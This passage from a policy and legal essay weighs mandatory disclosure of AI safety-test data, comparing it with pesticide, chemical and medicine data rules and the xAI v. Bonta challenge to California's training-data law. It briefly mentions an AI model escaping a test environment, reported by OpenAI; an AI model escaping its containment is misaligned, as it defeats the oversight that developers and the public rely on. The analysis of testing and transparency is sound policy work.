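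However, evaluation data mostly describe what a model does and reveal little about how to train it, which is the expensive secret. Knowing that a model had a 4 percent failure rate in a virus test, for example, would not help anyone train one. The main exceptions are reports that explain a training method or show that a promising one does not work, and the exclusion for training methods would cover most of those.

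Transcripts may be another exception. Musser describes how a third party can use a larger model's inputs and outputs to train a smaller model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. A few hundred test transcripts would add little to what a rival could collect as a paying customer. Millions of transcripts of an agent doing difficult work might be much more useful, which is a reason to publish only a sample.

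The third gain, learning a company's plans, depends on when the test data is disclosed. From tests of an unreleased model, rivals could learn what it can do and roughly when to expect it. After release, they can try the model themselves. An incident involving an unreleased model is harder to disclose without revealing plans, but the developer could usually describe the failure at once and wait until release to describe the model's other abilities.

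### What carries over between developers

A developer may be able to use a rival's safety test even if the rival's score is useless to it. A test suite, which can take months to build, includes the tasks, the grading software and often a simulated computer network for the model to attack. Another developer could copy the suite in minutes.

Threat models, which are accounts of how someone might cause harm and where AI would help, also transfer well between developers. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps. Any developer can use this test design without paying for it.

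General lessons about testing also transfer between developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* shows that standard tests limit how much computing an agent may use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. A developer that reads the paper can correct its own tests before it underestimates a dangerous model.

It is less clear that copying safeguards is a problem. If one company invents a better way to block requests for weapons and its rivals adopt it, the public is safer. The inventor loses an advantage only if customers were choosing it for its safety. Incident reports are similar. Anthropic searched its own records in July because OpenAI had revealed an escape from a test environment, and it would be strange to make Anthropic pay OpenAI for that information.

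The closest AI equivalent to a generic pesticide is a product built on another company's model. A reseller that does not change the model could rely entirely on the original developer's tests, but a company that fine-tunes it (trains it further on its own data) could rely on them only in part, because the extra training might add abilities or weaken safeguards.

Even here, a compensation law would make little difference, because a company that sells access to its model can include the cost of testing in the price. The law would matter mainly for models whose weights anyone can download free, and a developer that has given away the whole model has little reason to complain that someone used its test results.

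### What the tests cost

Pesticide studies are expensive enough for free-riding to matter. EPA's archived *Estimated Data Costs* estimates that the data for a new food-crop pesticide cost $9.9 million, counting the full price of 85 required items and half the price of another 50 that are required only in some cases. AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* (2024) gives the cost of the whole process, based on a survey of five large manufacturers conducted for an industry group. For AI, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of running public benchmarks, standard tests that anyone can use.

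| What the money bought | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and other registration data for one new food-crop pesticide | $9.9 million | EPA |
| Discovering, developing and registering one new pesticide ingredient, 2014–2019 | $301 million | AgbioInvestor |
| One AI agent's attempt to reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, one run each | About $40,000 | Hugging Face |
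| The same, with eight runs each | About $320,000 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | About $500 million | Epoch AI |

The pesticide data accounted for about 3 percent of the cost of the whole process. Running every benchmark eight times on all nine models would cost less than 0.1 percent of what OpenAI's final training runs cost, and about a seventh as much as a single cancer study in rats and mice. The gap between testing and training costs has probably widened since 2024. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as in 2023.

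These benchmarks mostly measure general ability, and tests for specific dangers can cost far more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a cybersecurity test from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a 50-flaw test would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, as much as one or two cancer studies, before anyone ran the test.

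A full national testing programme would still cost little compared with the industry's spending. In May 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to do its job properly, including $24.6 million a year to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to monitor AI and run the tests. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it spends the combined $38.3 million for those two items in about nine hours.

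The cost is a much bigger obstacle for outsiders. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that running one popular coding benchmark on some models now costs thousands of dollars, and that newer tests are becoming too expensive for academic and independent testers. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimated that thorough, timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. University groups and journalists would therefore save the most from free access to developers' tests, and they are not going to build a competing model.

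### What companies already give away

Developers publish a good deal of safety work without payment. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI built a cheaper version of the research-paper test in the table because many groups could not afford the full one. Dozens of contributors have put their evaluation results in a shared repository. If test methods were as commercially valuable as pesticide studies, companies would be unlikely to give them away.

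AI developers also seem slow to adopt the safety practices their rivals publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best published practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have free-ridden on their rivals' safety policies but mostly had not.

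This evidence is biased, because companies choose what to publish and may be keeping the valuable parts. But McGarity and Shapiro argue that manufacturers should have to prove they need secrecy, and their argument is stronger for companies that already publish so much. If a developer claims a test method is too valuable to disclose, a regulator could require it to show what the method cost and what a rival would save.

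Sharing test data would also reduce waste. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run much the same tests, because the earlier results were published as a single score that nobody could build on. Some repetition is still useful, because a second team may find that the first result was luck. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate could fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. With the full records, the second team could also spend some of its money on new variations of the test.

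### Testing less and saying less

Developers would still have reasons to test less even if no rival ever read the results. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Its silence makes customers only somewhat suspicious, because it may not have tested. When disclosure is mandatory, the company can't hide a bad result, so testing is worth less to it.

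Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company will earn $100 million if customers know it is safe, $36 million if they know it is dangerous, and $64 million if they know it is untested. If the company must disclose its results, testing brings an average profit of $68 million, only $4 million more than not testing.

Now suppose disclosure is voluntary, and a silent company earns $54 million because customers think it might be hiding something. A company that tests earns $100 million after a good result and $54 million after a bad one, for an average of $77 million. Testing is now worth $23 million. If the test costs $10 million, the company will run it only if it can hide the result.

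Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure can be better because companies test more and so report more favorable results, which help people choose safe products. This argument fits the worst AI risks poorly, because their economic model assumes that the harm falls on customers, who can refuse to buy. An epidemic would mostly harm people who had never used the AI model that helped cause it, and they would benefit most from disclosure of the results a company would rather hide.

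The effect on testing would disappear if the government could control testing perfectly, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. A list of compulsory AI tests would have similar gaps, though officials could add tests after each unexpected problem.

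Lyndon makes the opposite prediction in *Secrecy and Access in an Innovation Intensive Economy*. She thinks companies might do more research on health and environmental effects if they lost the broad option of secrecy. She has no measurements to support this, but she does cite an amnesty between 1991 and 1996 in which manufacturers gave the government 11,000 old, unpublished studies and reports of adverse reactions, which could do the public little good while nobody outside the companies saw them.

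Developers could also keep testing but write vaguer reports. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Some later versions were weaker or less specific than earlier ones, without a clear explanation. These findings do not prove that disclosure laws cause vagueness, because the frameworks are policies rather than test results and the companies wrote them before California's law took effect. But California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives the developers' lawyers another reason to avoid precise promises. A disclosure law would have to specify the contents of a test report in enough detail that a developer could not comply by writing "we found the risk acceptable".

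### Foreign developers

FIFRA requires every reader to sign a form, which is meant to keep studies from foreign pesticide producers. This can work, more or less, when an agency hands out copies one at a time, but not when a document is on a public website, where a foreign developer could download it without having to lie. Congress could require signatures and forbid reposting, but AI researchers would then face the same obstacles that toxicologists face now.

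American AI companies would probably lose less from disclosure to foreign readers than pesticide makers feared losing, because their tests would not help a rival get approval abroad. A European official who wants to know whether a French model is dangerous needs tests of the French model. The French developer could use an American report mostly to improve its own testing methods, which would benefit Americans too, because a cyberattack by a foreign model can easily cross a border.

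Attack methods are different, but the exclusion for dangerous information would already keep those from everybody, foreign or not.

### Why payment for reuse needs a licence

FIFRA's payment rules work because a competitor has to apply to EPA, and offer to pay for the data it cites, before it can sell its product. An AI developer that used a rival's published test suite would normally do so on its own computers, where outsiders could not see it. Even if the rival found out, it would have no application or promise of payment to rely on. If the developer refused to pay, no agency could take away its permission to sell, because American developers do not need permission. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require do not change that. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models comes closer, but a power to stop a few models would not by itself make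 every developer apply for approval and list the tests it had used.

Congress could instead let the owner of a test suite sue for payment. The owner would have to prove that a rival had used the suite, probably from the rival's internal records, which the rival would no doubt claim as trade secrets.

McGarity and Shapiro expected compensation to involve high transaction costs, because someone must decide which studies count, what they are worth and how to divide the bill among several users, and the pesticide arbitrations proved them right. If three rivals reused a $3 million test suite and all four companies shared the cost equally, each rival would owe $750,000, and a hearing like Stauffer's could cost much of that.

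Charging for a safety test also discourages people from using it. A pesticide company has to meet EPA's data requirements whatever they cost, but an AI developer could switch to a cheaper and worse test. *The Welfare Economics of Sharing Fixed Costs of Product Safety* notes a related problem with pesticides, where compensation could exceed all of a generic company's future profits.

A period of exclusive use would be even worse for test suites, because it would bar rivals from using the best available test for a dangerous capability. McGarity and Shapiro proposed a milder version for pesticides and drugs. All the data would become public immediately, but for a fixed period agencies would not rely on them to approve a competitor's product. Congress or an expert body would set one period for each class of products, and manufacturers would have to prove how long a period they needed. This would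 avoid arguments over the value of each study, but it too requires an agency that approves products.

The period of protection would also have to be much shorter for AI. A new pesticide ingredient takes an average of 11.4 years to reach farmers, according to Whitmore's *Innovation Crisis?*, so ten years of protection is not absurd. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026. In a market that moves this fast, delaying publication of a commercially sensitive method for a few months would give its owner a useful head start. A delay needs no licence, but it should not apply to incidents or to results that show serious danger.

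### A common testing fund

Another option is to charge every large developer for shared tests, whether or not it uses them, so that nobody would have to trace who had copied what. New York and Illinois already make large developers pay a share of the cost of administering their AI laws, and a legislature could add this charge to those payments.

Suppose only three companies pay into a fund of $38.3 million a year, the sum of IFP's figures for developing and running tests. They are Anthropic, OpenAI and a small developer with revenue of $600 million, just above California's threshold for a large developer. The table rounds down OpenAI's annual rate of revenue, which You and Bye put at over $40 billion in August.

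| Company | Annual rate of revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $12.8 million | $23.6 million |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $12.8 million | $14.5 million |
| Small developer | $600 million | $12.8 million | $218,000 |

An equal share would take about 2 percent of the small developer's revenue and almost none of the other two companies' revenue. If the companies paid by revenue, each would owe about $363 for every $1 million it earned. IFP's figures leave out computing, contractors and other overheads. IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISI, which would also do other work, would cost $84 million. If the companies split that amount by revenue, the small developer would pay about $477,000.

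A real fund would have more members, which would lower these shares but lead to arguments about what to count. Google earns most of its money from advertising and would object to paying a share based on that revenue. Counting only AI revenue would be fairer, but accountants would have to decide how much of a search advertisement's price was due to a language model. Charging by the computing power used in training would avoid this problem, but the fund's officials would need figures that developers prefer to keep secret.

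The fund could publish its threat models and general methods but keep some of its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Cisco's chief AI scientist told Axios that when every model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Developers should also keep running their own tests, because if they all relied on one shared suite, they would all miss the same dangers.

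Money alone would not give the fund's testers enough time with the models. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days before a release instead of the weeks they used to get. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because developers grant access voluntarily, testers have to "stay on their good side". The law would need to guarantee access as well as funding, and let people whom the developers could not dismiss choose the tests.

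## Whether courts would uphold a disclosure right for AI

No court has ruled on a law that makes AI developers publish their full safety tests. The nearest case is about training data. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him enforcing AB 2013, which took effect three days later.

### What xAI objects to

AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train it. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including where the datasets came from, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include personal information and why the developer cleaned them. The law covers models released as far back as 2022. It sets no penalties, so the state would probably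 enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that AB 2013, unlike the state safety laws, has no exception for trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries anyway. xAI posted one the day after it sued, but said California might demand a fuller version that would reveal its trade secrets.

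xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional claims. The first is that the law takes its property. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It argues that publication would be an automatic taking because it would end xAI's right to exclude others, which the Supreme Court protected in *Cedar Point*. If the *Penn Central* factors apply instead, xAI says that it began developing its models in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and that competitors would get most of the benefit.

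Second, xAI claims that California is forcing it to speak. The First Amendment protects the choice to withhold facts as well as the choice to state them. xAI adds that the California law favours some viewpoints, because it exempts models built for security, aircraft or national defence, and because legislative analysts hoped that the summaries would help people identify bias.

Finally, xAI calls the law too vague to obey. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and the company says it cannot tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

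### A ruling on a thin complaint

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), it failed to do so on any of its three claims.

The takings claim failed for lack of detail. xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter commercially, but it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but he could not tell from the complaint whether xAI's were.

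xAI came closer on speech. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between competing products, and he applied an intermediate standard of review. He did not believe that consumers would find the information useless, but he had too little evidence to say whether California was demanding more than it needed. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim, which was not enough for an injunction. As for vagueness, he observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint with no apparent difficulty.

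Bernal's ruling is a weak precedent for a law modelled on section 10(d) of FIFRA, because xAI had not shown him a trade secret and he did not decide whether California may publish one belonging to an AI company. A developer ordered to publish its method of rewriting test requests could identify the paragraph at issue, prove what the method cost and explain how a rival would use it. A precisely drafted law would be easier to defend against a vagueness claim, but it would also make it easier for developers to identify the secrets they stood to lose.

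xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. California argued that the summaries were factual product information and that xAI had still not named a secret it would have to reveal. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. When the court heard the case on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

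Popular AI found no decision on the appeal as of 28 November. A decision would settle only whether to suspend the law for now, since Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

### Oregon's drug price law

Bernal relied heavily on *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, which the Ninth Circuit had decided in August 2025. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade association, had challenged an Oregon law that requires companies to explain certain price increases in a narrative covering all the major factors, financial or otherwise. The state posts these reports online. It generally leaves out trade secrets, but officials can publish those too if they decide that the public interest requires it.

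Sunstein's *Can a State Destroy Trade Secrets Through Regulation?* reports that the trial court held this exception to be an unconstitutional taking and that Oregon appealed. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law. xAI's motion quotes the appeals court as recognising that disclosure entirely extinguishes a trade secret's value, so the court did not treat a total loss of secrecy as decisive. According to PhRMA, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026), the judges thought companies in a highly regulated industry could not expect their secrets to stay confidential. PhRMA lost the case and has reason to make the holding sound broad. Oregon's officials must also consider the public interest before they release a secret, and xAI's motion contrasts AB 2013 with laws that require such case-by-case decisions.

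On the free speech claim, the Ninth Circuit treated the price reports as commercial speech, even though they were not advertisements, because they gave "product-specific economic information" that was useful to consumers and had no separate expressive meaning. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law satisfied it.

PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in February 2026, now as *PhRMA v. O'Day*, after the Oregon official who currently enforces the law. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) gives the two questions it raised:

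- whether a reporting law gets intermediate review, and survives it, merely because it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product;
- whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can never have a reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets.

xAI filed a brief in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* on 26 March, according to the Supreme Court's docket (2026). On 22 June the Court asked the federal government for its views before deciding whether to take the case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the Court hears 70 to 75 percent of such cases. According to Morgan, a lawyer who wants the Oregon law struck down, xAI warns in its brief that a state could otherwise demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting.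 Judge Forrest asked about much the same problem in November.

The first question matters more to AI developers. If PhRMA won on it, every state law that requires developers to describe their products would be harder to defend. The second may not affect developers much either way, because they can already argue that their industry is far less regulated than the drug industry.

### Results, opinions and incidents as compelled speech

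Compensation would not answer a claim about speech. The government can pay for property it takes, but it cannot buy a company's silence back. Courts choose between three tests when a law makes a company speak:

- *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, is the most lenient. The government may require a business to state purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome.
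- Intermediate review, from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires a law that directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a law fitted tightly to it.

xAI argues that the *Zauderer* test is only for misleading advertisements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, answers that the Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in 2019. It compares the summaries to the list of ingredients on a food packet, and points out that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued that the data were secret. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favours relaxed review for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

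Test results are the easiest part of a safety disclosure law to defend because they are facts about a product, such as that a model's safeguards failed in 20 of 500 trials, or that each trial allowed a certain number of attempts. But courts do not always review laws that compel factual disclosures leniently. In *Riley* (1988), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a law that made professional fundraisers say what percentage of donations had reached charities. To get lenient review, a state would first have to establish that test results are commercial speech. That should be manageable for a model on sale, but harder for one that the developer uses only internally, because it has no customers who need help choosing.

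A duty to disclose opinions about risk would be harder to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated controversial kinds of content. The court thought a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but not its opinions about those policies or its reasons for them. A duty to explain why a catastrophic risk is acceptable seems to require similar opinions and reasons. Oregon's law also requires drug companies to give reasons for their prices, and it survived, perhaps because a company can explain a price without taking sides on a contested political subject.

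Courts could find statements about AI risk controversial or uncontroversial, depending on the claim. People disagree fiercely about whether an AI model might escape human control, but whether a model exceeded its developer's own limit is a narrower question. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit refused to let California require a cancer warning for glyphosate because the warning was scientifically controversial. A safety law would therefore have a better chance in court if it released the developer's original conclusion, in the developer's own words, than if it required a new one or prescribed the wording.

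The date of an incident, the model version, the systems the model entered and the damage are facts, but the cause is often an interpretation. Many of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models in training or testing, so the consumer's interest in choosing a product would be a poor justification for disclosure. The state would have to rely on its interest in protecting victims and preventing a repeat. That interest might satisfy even strict scrutiny for a break-in at a hospital, but probably not for every unexpected result in a laboratory.

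Who publishes the data may also matter. According to PPC Land, Bernal distinguished a duty to report to the government from a duty to address the public directly. He read *Stolfi* to mean that courts generally apply strict scrutiny to a duty to address the public unless the speech is commercial. AB 2013 makes the developer publish, while FIFRA leaves that to EPA. Having an agency publish the data might help, but the law in *X Corp.* also required social media companies to submit reports, and the court still applied strict scrutiny. An agency's own reviews of the data avoid the problem altogether, because they are the government's speech.

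### Takings claims against a detailed law

Hattingh knows of no company that has won by arguing that disclosing a trade secret is automatically a taking. Judge Selya accepted something close to that argument in the cigarette case, but only as an additional reason. A court would more likely weigh the *Penn Central* factors.

The economic harm would depend on what the law covered, since rivals learn little from a failure rate but more from a test method. The character of the law should favour the government more than it does under AB 2013, because safety tests are more obviously connected to preventing deaths than the size of a dataset is. A state could even quote xAI, which complains in its motion that AB 2013 does not make developers warn people of dangers. xAI also says there that reports from developers or outside certifiers who test how well models work are "far more useful to consumers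 than raw data". However, Hattingh acknowledges that a state could serve some of the public's interest by showing sensitive information only to regulators, and a developer would make that argument.

Most of the dispute would be about whether AI developers could reasonably expect their test data to stay secret. Monsanto lost its claim to studies it submitted after 1978 because it got a registration in return, but AI developers get no licence. Hattingh suggests that California could call AB 2013 a condition of selling in its market, though *Horne* and the cigarette case both make that argument harder. States could instead rely on *Stolfi*, in which the Ninth Circuit let Oregon publish the trade secrets of new drugs' makers even though the state does not license those drugs.

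That route works only if companies should have expected disclosure. xAI says it had no warning in 2023. Hattingh replies that the industry was too new for anyone to rely on a tradition of secrecy, and that California already requires disclosures about goods as different as cookware, cleaning products and pesticides. This argument seems right for summaries but is less convincing for full test records, which companies in most industries would expect to keep secret unless a law specifically said otherwise.

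#### Do the redaction clauses promise secrecy?

The redaction clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws only let developers leave information out of particular public documents. They do not guarantee that no later law will require its disclosure. Developers could still argue that these clauses are promises to protect their secrets, like the promise in the 1972 pesticide law that Monsanto could rely on. That promise was different because it covered what EPA would do with data it already held.

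The incident reports and summaries of internal risks that California keeps confidential are a bigger problem. If the legislature repealed their exemption from public records requests and published those already filed, a developer could compare them to Monsanto's studies from the 1970s. The legislature justified the exemption by public safety, not trade secrecy, but a court might decide that the reason made no difference to a company that had relied on the exemption.

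Hattingh warns that companies' expectations become more entrenched as they plan around them, which makes the rules harder to change. A state that may want more disclosure later could amend its redaction clause now to say that the clause creates no right to secrecy under any other law.

#### Old tests and new ones

Suppose a developer invents a test method in 2025, describes some results in a confidential report to California in 2027, and uses the method again on a new model in 2029. A disclosure law takes effect on 1 January 2028.

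The 2027 report would be the riskiest to publish, because the state had promised to keep it confidential. Records of 2025 tests that the developer never shared would be the next riskiest. Nobody promised to protect them, but the developer received nothing in exchange for them and could not have known the law was coming. AB 2013 has the same weakness. Hattingh thinks California's market-access argument is considerably weaker for models released before the law, since their developers can no longer choose to stay out of the market.

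The 2029 test is the safest to disclose. If a licensing law required the test, *Monsanto* suggests that the developer would lose its claim by submitting the record, even though it invented the method four years earlier. Under a law without a licence, the developer could still argue that it had invested in the method before 2028. The results would be new, so a legislature worried about this argument could release them and withhold methods that predate the law.

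### Congress or a state

Congress could pass a disclosure law with less legal risk than a state could. The First Amendment and the Takings Clause would apply to both, but a company objecting to a federal disclosure could normally sue the United States for compensation under the Tucker Act, so a court would have little reason to block the law as a taking.

The Tucker Act does not cover claims against states, but owners can usually seek compensation in state court. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that federal courts should not issue injunctions where such a remedy is available. xAI argues that California must not enforce AB 2013 because the law provides no compensation. It cites *PhRMA v. Williams* (2023), in which another federal appeals court let drug makers seek an injunction against a Minnesota requirement to give away insulin, because they would have had to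 sue repeatedly to recover its value. A developer that had to publish a report on every new model could make the same argument. A state would be wise to put a remedy in the statute and to argue in court that compensation is available, which Massachusetts did not do.

State laws, unlike federal ones, can also be challenged for placing too heavy a burden on trade between states. PhRMA also made this claim against Oregon, and its *Joint Status Report and Motion for Stay* (2026) shows that the trial court had still not decided it in January. The argument is a good one for AI developers, because competitors everywhere can read a report on a public website, whichever state required it.

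One company can challenge several state laws at once. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports that xAI sued Colorado over its AI law in April 2026. Simpson thinks the California case could weaken transparency laws across the country.

### Musser's advice

Musser offers legislators four suggestions, which he presents as ways to reduce risk, not as predictions. The most useful are about secrecy and payment.

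He advises governments that collect data in return for a benefit not to promise that the data will stay confidential. This advice follows directly from *Monsanto* and is easy to write into a law. If the government has no benefit to offer, however, leaving out the promise does less to protect a disclosure law in court, because the developer still owns its secrets under state law. Leaving it out could also make developers less candid.

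A time-limited promise of confidentiality would deal with some of this. The state could keep an incident report confidential until the developer had finished urgent repairs, or for 90 days at most, and say from the start that it would then publish the report. The developer could reasonably expect secrecy only for that period.

Musser recommends a process outside the courts for deciding how much to pay companies for their trade secrets. He argues that if companies can take their claims there, judges are less likely to strike down the whole law or second-guess the sums awarded. The process would not help against a free speech claim, though, and it would be difficult to run. Pesticide arbitrators struggled to agree on what one competitor should pay for a study. Arbitrators of AI claims would have to estimate what a company loses when its secret is disclosed to every competitor in the world,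 and taxpayers would pay the compensation.

A state could limit the compensation it might owe by having an independent valuer estimate the developer's loss before publication. Officials could then pay, narrow the request or drop it. They might drop too many requests, particularly if developers claimed enormous losses to scare them off, so the valuer should follow *Monsanto* and exclude any loss that comes from customers learning that a product is dangerous.

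Musser also suggests relying less on transparency and preparing for litigation. He points out that companies might prefer meeting a clear numerical standard to publishing their methods, but somebody would still have to check that they met it. On litigation, he notes that governments can sometimes take property without payment in an emergency, and that states have more freedom when they protect public health. A permanent reporting duty is hard to describe as an emergency measure. The public health argument is better, although it failed in the case over the Massachusetts cigarette law.

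### Three statutes, from safest to riskiest

A legislature could require disclosure in exchange for protection from some lawsuits, in exchange for a licence, or in exchange for nothing.

| Statute | Takings risk | Speech risk | Who could avoid disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Low | Low | Any developer willing to face ordinary lawsuits |
| Licence | Low for dangerous models, higher for others | Moderate | A developer that does nothing requiring the licence |
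| Bare mandate | High for valuable methods, lower for results | Moderate to high | No developer the law covers |

A licence conditioned on disclosure has the better precedent, because *Monsanto* concerned a licence. A safe harbour from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure still seems slightly less risky. A developer that refuses it can keep its secrets and go on selling its models, so it would be hard to argue that the government was making its business depend on disclosure. Protection from lawsuits over a model's harms is also closely related to information about those harms, which matters under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. But if a legislature made liability so severe that no developer could realistically refuse the safe harbour, a court could treat the offer as a mandate.

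A licence is riskier because a developer that refuses it must leave the market. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court accepted disclosure in exchange for permission to sell dangerous pesticides, but rejected a similar bargain for raisins. Some AI models are dangerous, while others are ordinary products. A court would probably accept disclosure as a condition of selling a model that can help someone make a virus. Requiring a licence for every chatbot would be easier to challenge, because the rule would also cover ordinary products, as the raisin rule did.

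A bare mandate would need the most careful drafting. It should cover only tests run after it takes effect, focus on results and incident facts, and require developers to file their records with an agency. The agency should have to find that the public needs a trade secret for safety before releasing it, and the statute should specify how the owner can claim payment. Such a mandate would have a fair chance of being upheld in the Ninth Circuit while *Stolfi* stands. In the First Circuit, a state would also have to persuade judges that its law was better than Massachusetts's cigarette law.

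## Restricted access and other ways to open safety data

Section 10(d) of FIFRA is one way to handle the conflict between disclosing safety data and protecting trade secrets. Regulators of industrial chemicals, European pesticides and medicines have adopted others, and in 2026 two AI developers began letting selected outsiders read records that are not public.

### Chemicals: secrecy claims that expire

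The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) governs most industrial chemicals in the United States. Like FIFRA, it removes trade secret protection from health and safety studies, except for details that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. Unlike FIFRA, it also covers studies of new chemicals that EPA is still reviewing, so people can use the studies before the agency decides whether to restrict the chemical. It also doesn't share FIFRA's ban on disclosing data to foreign producers.

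Congress tightened the rules for other secrecy claims in 2016. A company must now justify most claims when it files the information, though some kinds of information, such as customer lists and sales figures, need no justification. EPA must check nearly every claim that hides the identity of a chemical on the market and at least a quarter of the rest, generally within 90 days. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again, so the earliest ones under the new rules reached their limit in June 2026.

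Before 2016, EPA rarely made companies defend their confidentiality claims. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95 percent of companies' notices of new chemicals contained information marked confidential.

Spot checks would also suit AI redactions. An attorney general's office might not have the staff to read every redaction, but it could check a random quarter of them, and developers would not know in advance which ones. But ten years would be much too long for most AI secrets.

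### European pesticides and medicines

When a company applies for approval of a pesticide ingredient, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes the supporting studies soon after officials accept the application for review. EFSA has done this since March 2021, and anyone can download the studies. The company can request confidentiality only for certain kinds of information, such as its manufacturing process, and must show that publication could do it significant harm. EFSA or a national authority rules on the request. Rivals can read the studies but cannot use them to get their own products approved while the data are protected.

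Companies must also notify EFSA of each study they commission for an application. If they leave one out without a good reason, officials can refuse to accept the application. The rule should make it harder to hide studies like those researchers found in EPA's files but not in Europe's. It resembles the idea of making AI developers register evaluations before running them.

The new law followed a long dispute over glyphosate. Under EU rules on environmental information, a company's commercial interests cannot outweigh disclosure if the information relates to "emissions into the environment". Greenpeace and another campaign group used this phrase to demand a confidential part of the original glyphosate file. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that emissions include pesticides sprayed in realistic conditions, as well as factory smoke, and that the phrase covers information about the effects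 of emissions. But it found the lower court's reading of the phrase too broad, and in 2018 the lower court ruled against releasing the documents, which dealt largely with glyphosate's composition and impurities.

Four members of the European Parliament and a separate applicant had more success in March 2019, when the lower court held that EFSA could not use commercial grounds to withhold the toxicity and cancer studies they wanted. European judges had thus used one ambiguous phrase about emissions to reach roughly the same division between test results and recipes as FIFRA. That phrase would not help with AI, because a chatbot's answers are not emissions. An AI statute would have to refer directly to effects on people outside the company.

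The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began publishing the clinical reports behind new medicines in October 2016. It reviews each redaction a company proposes. In its first year it published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines, and reported that only 0.01 percent of them contained commercial redactions. Companies sued over the agency's release of reports in response to individual requests. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice refused to presume that clinical reports are confidential, so the company had to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it.

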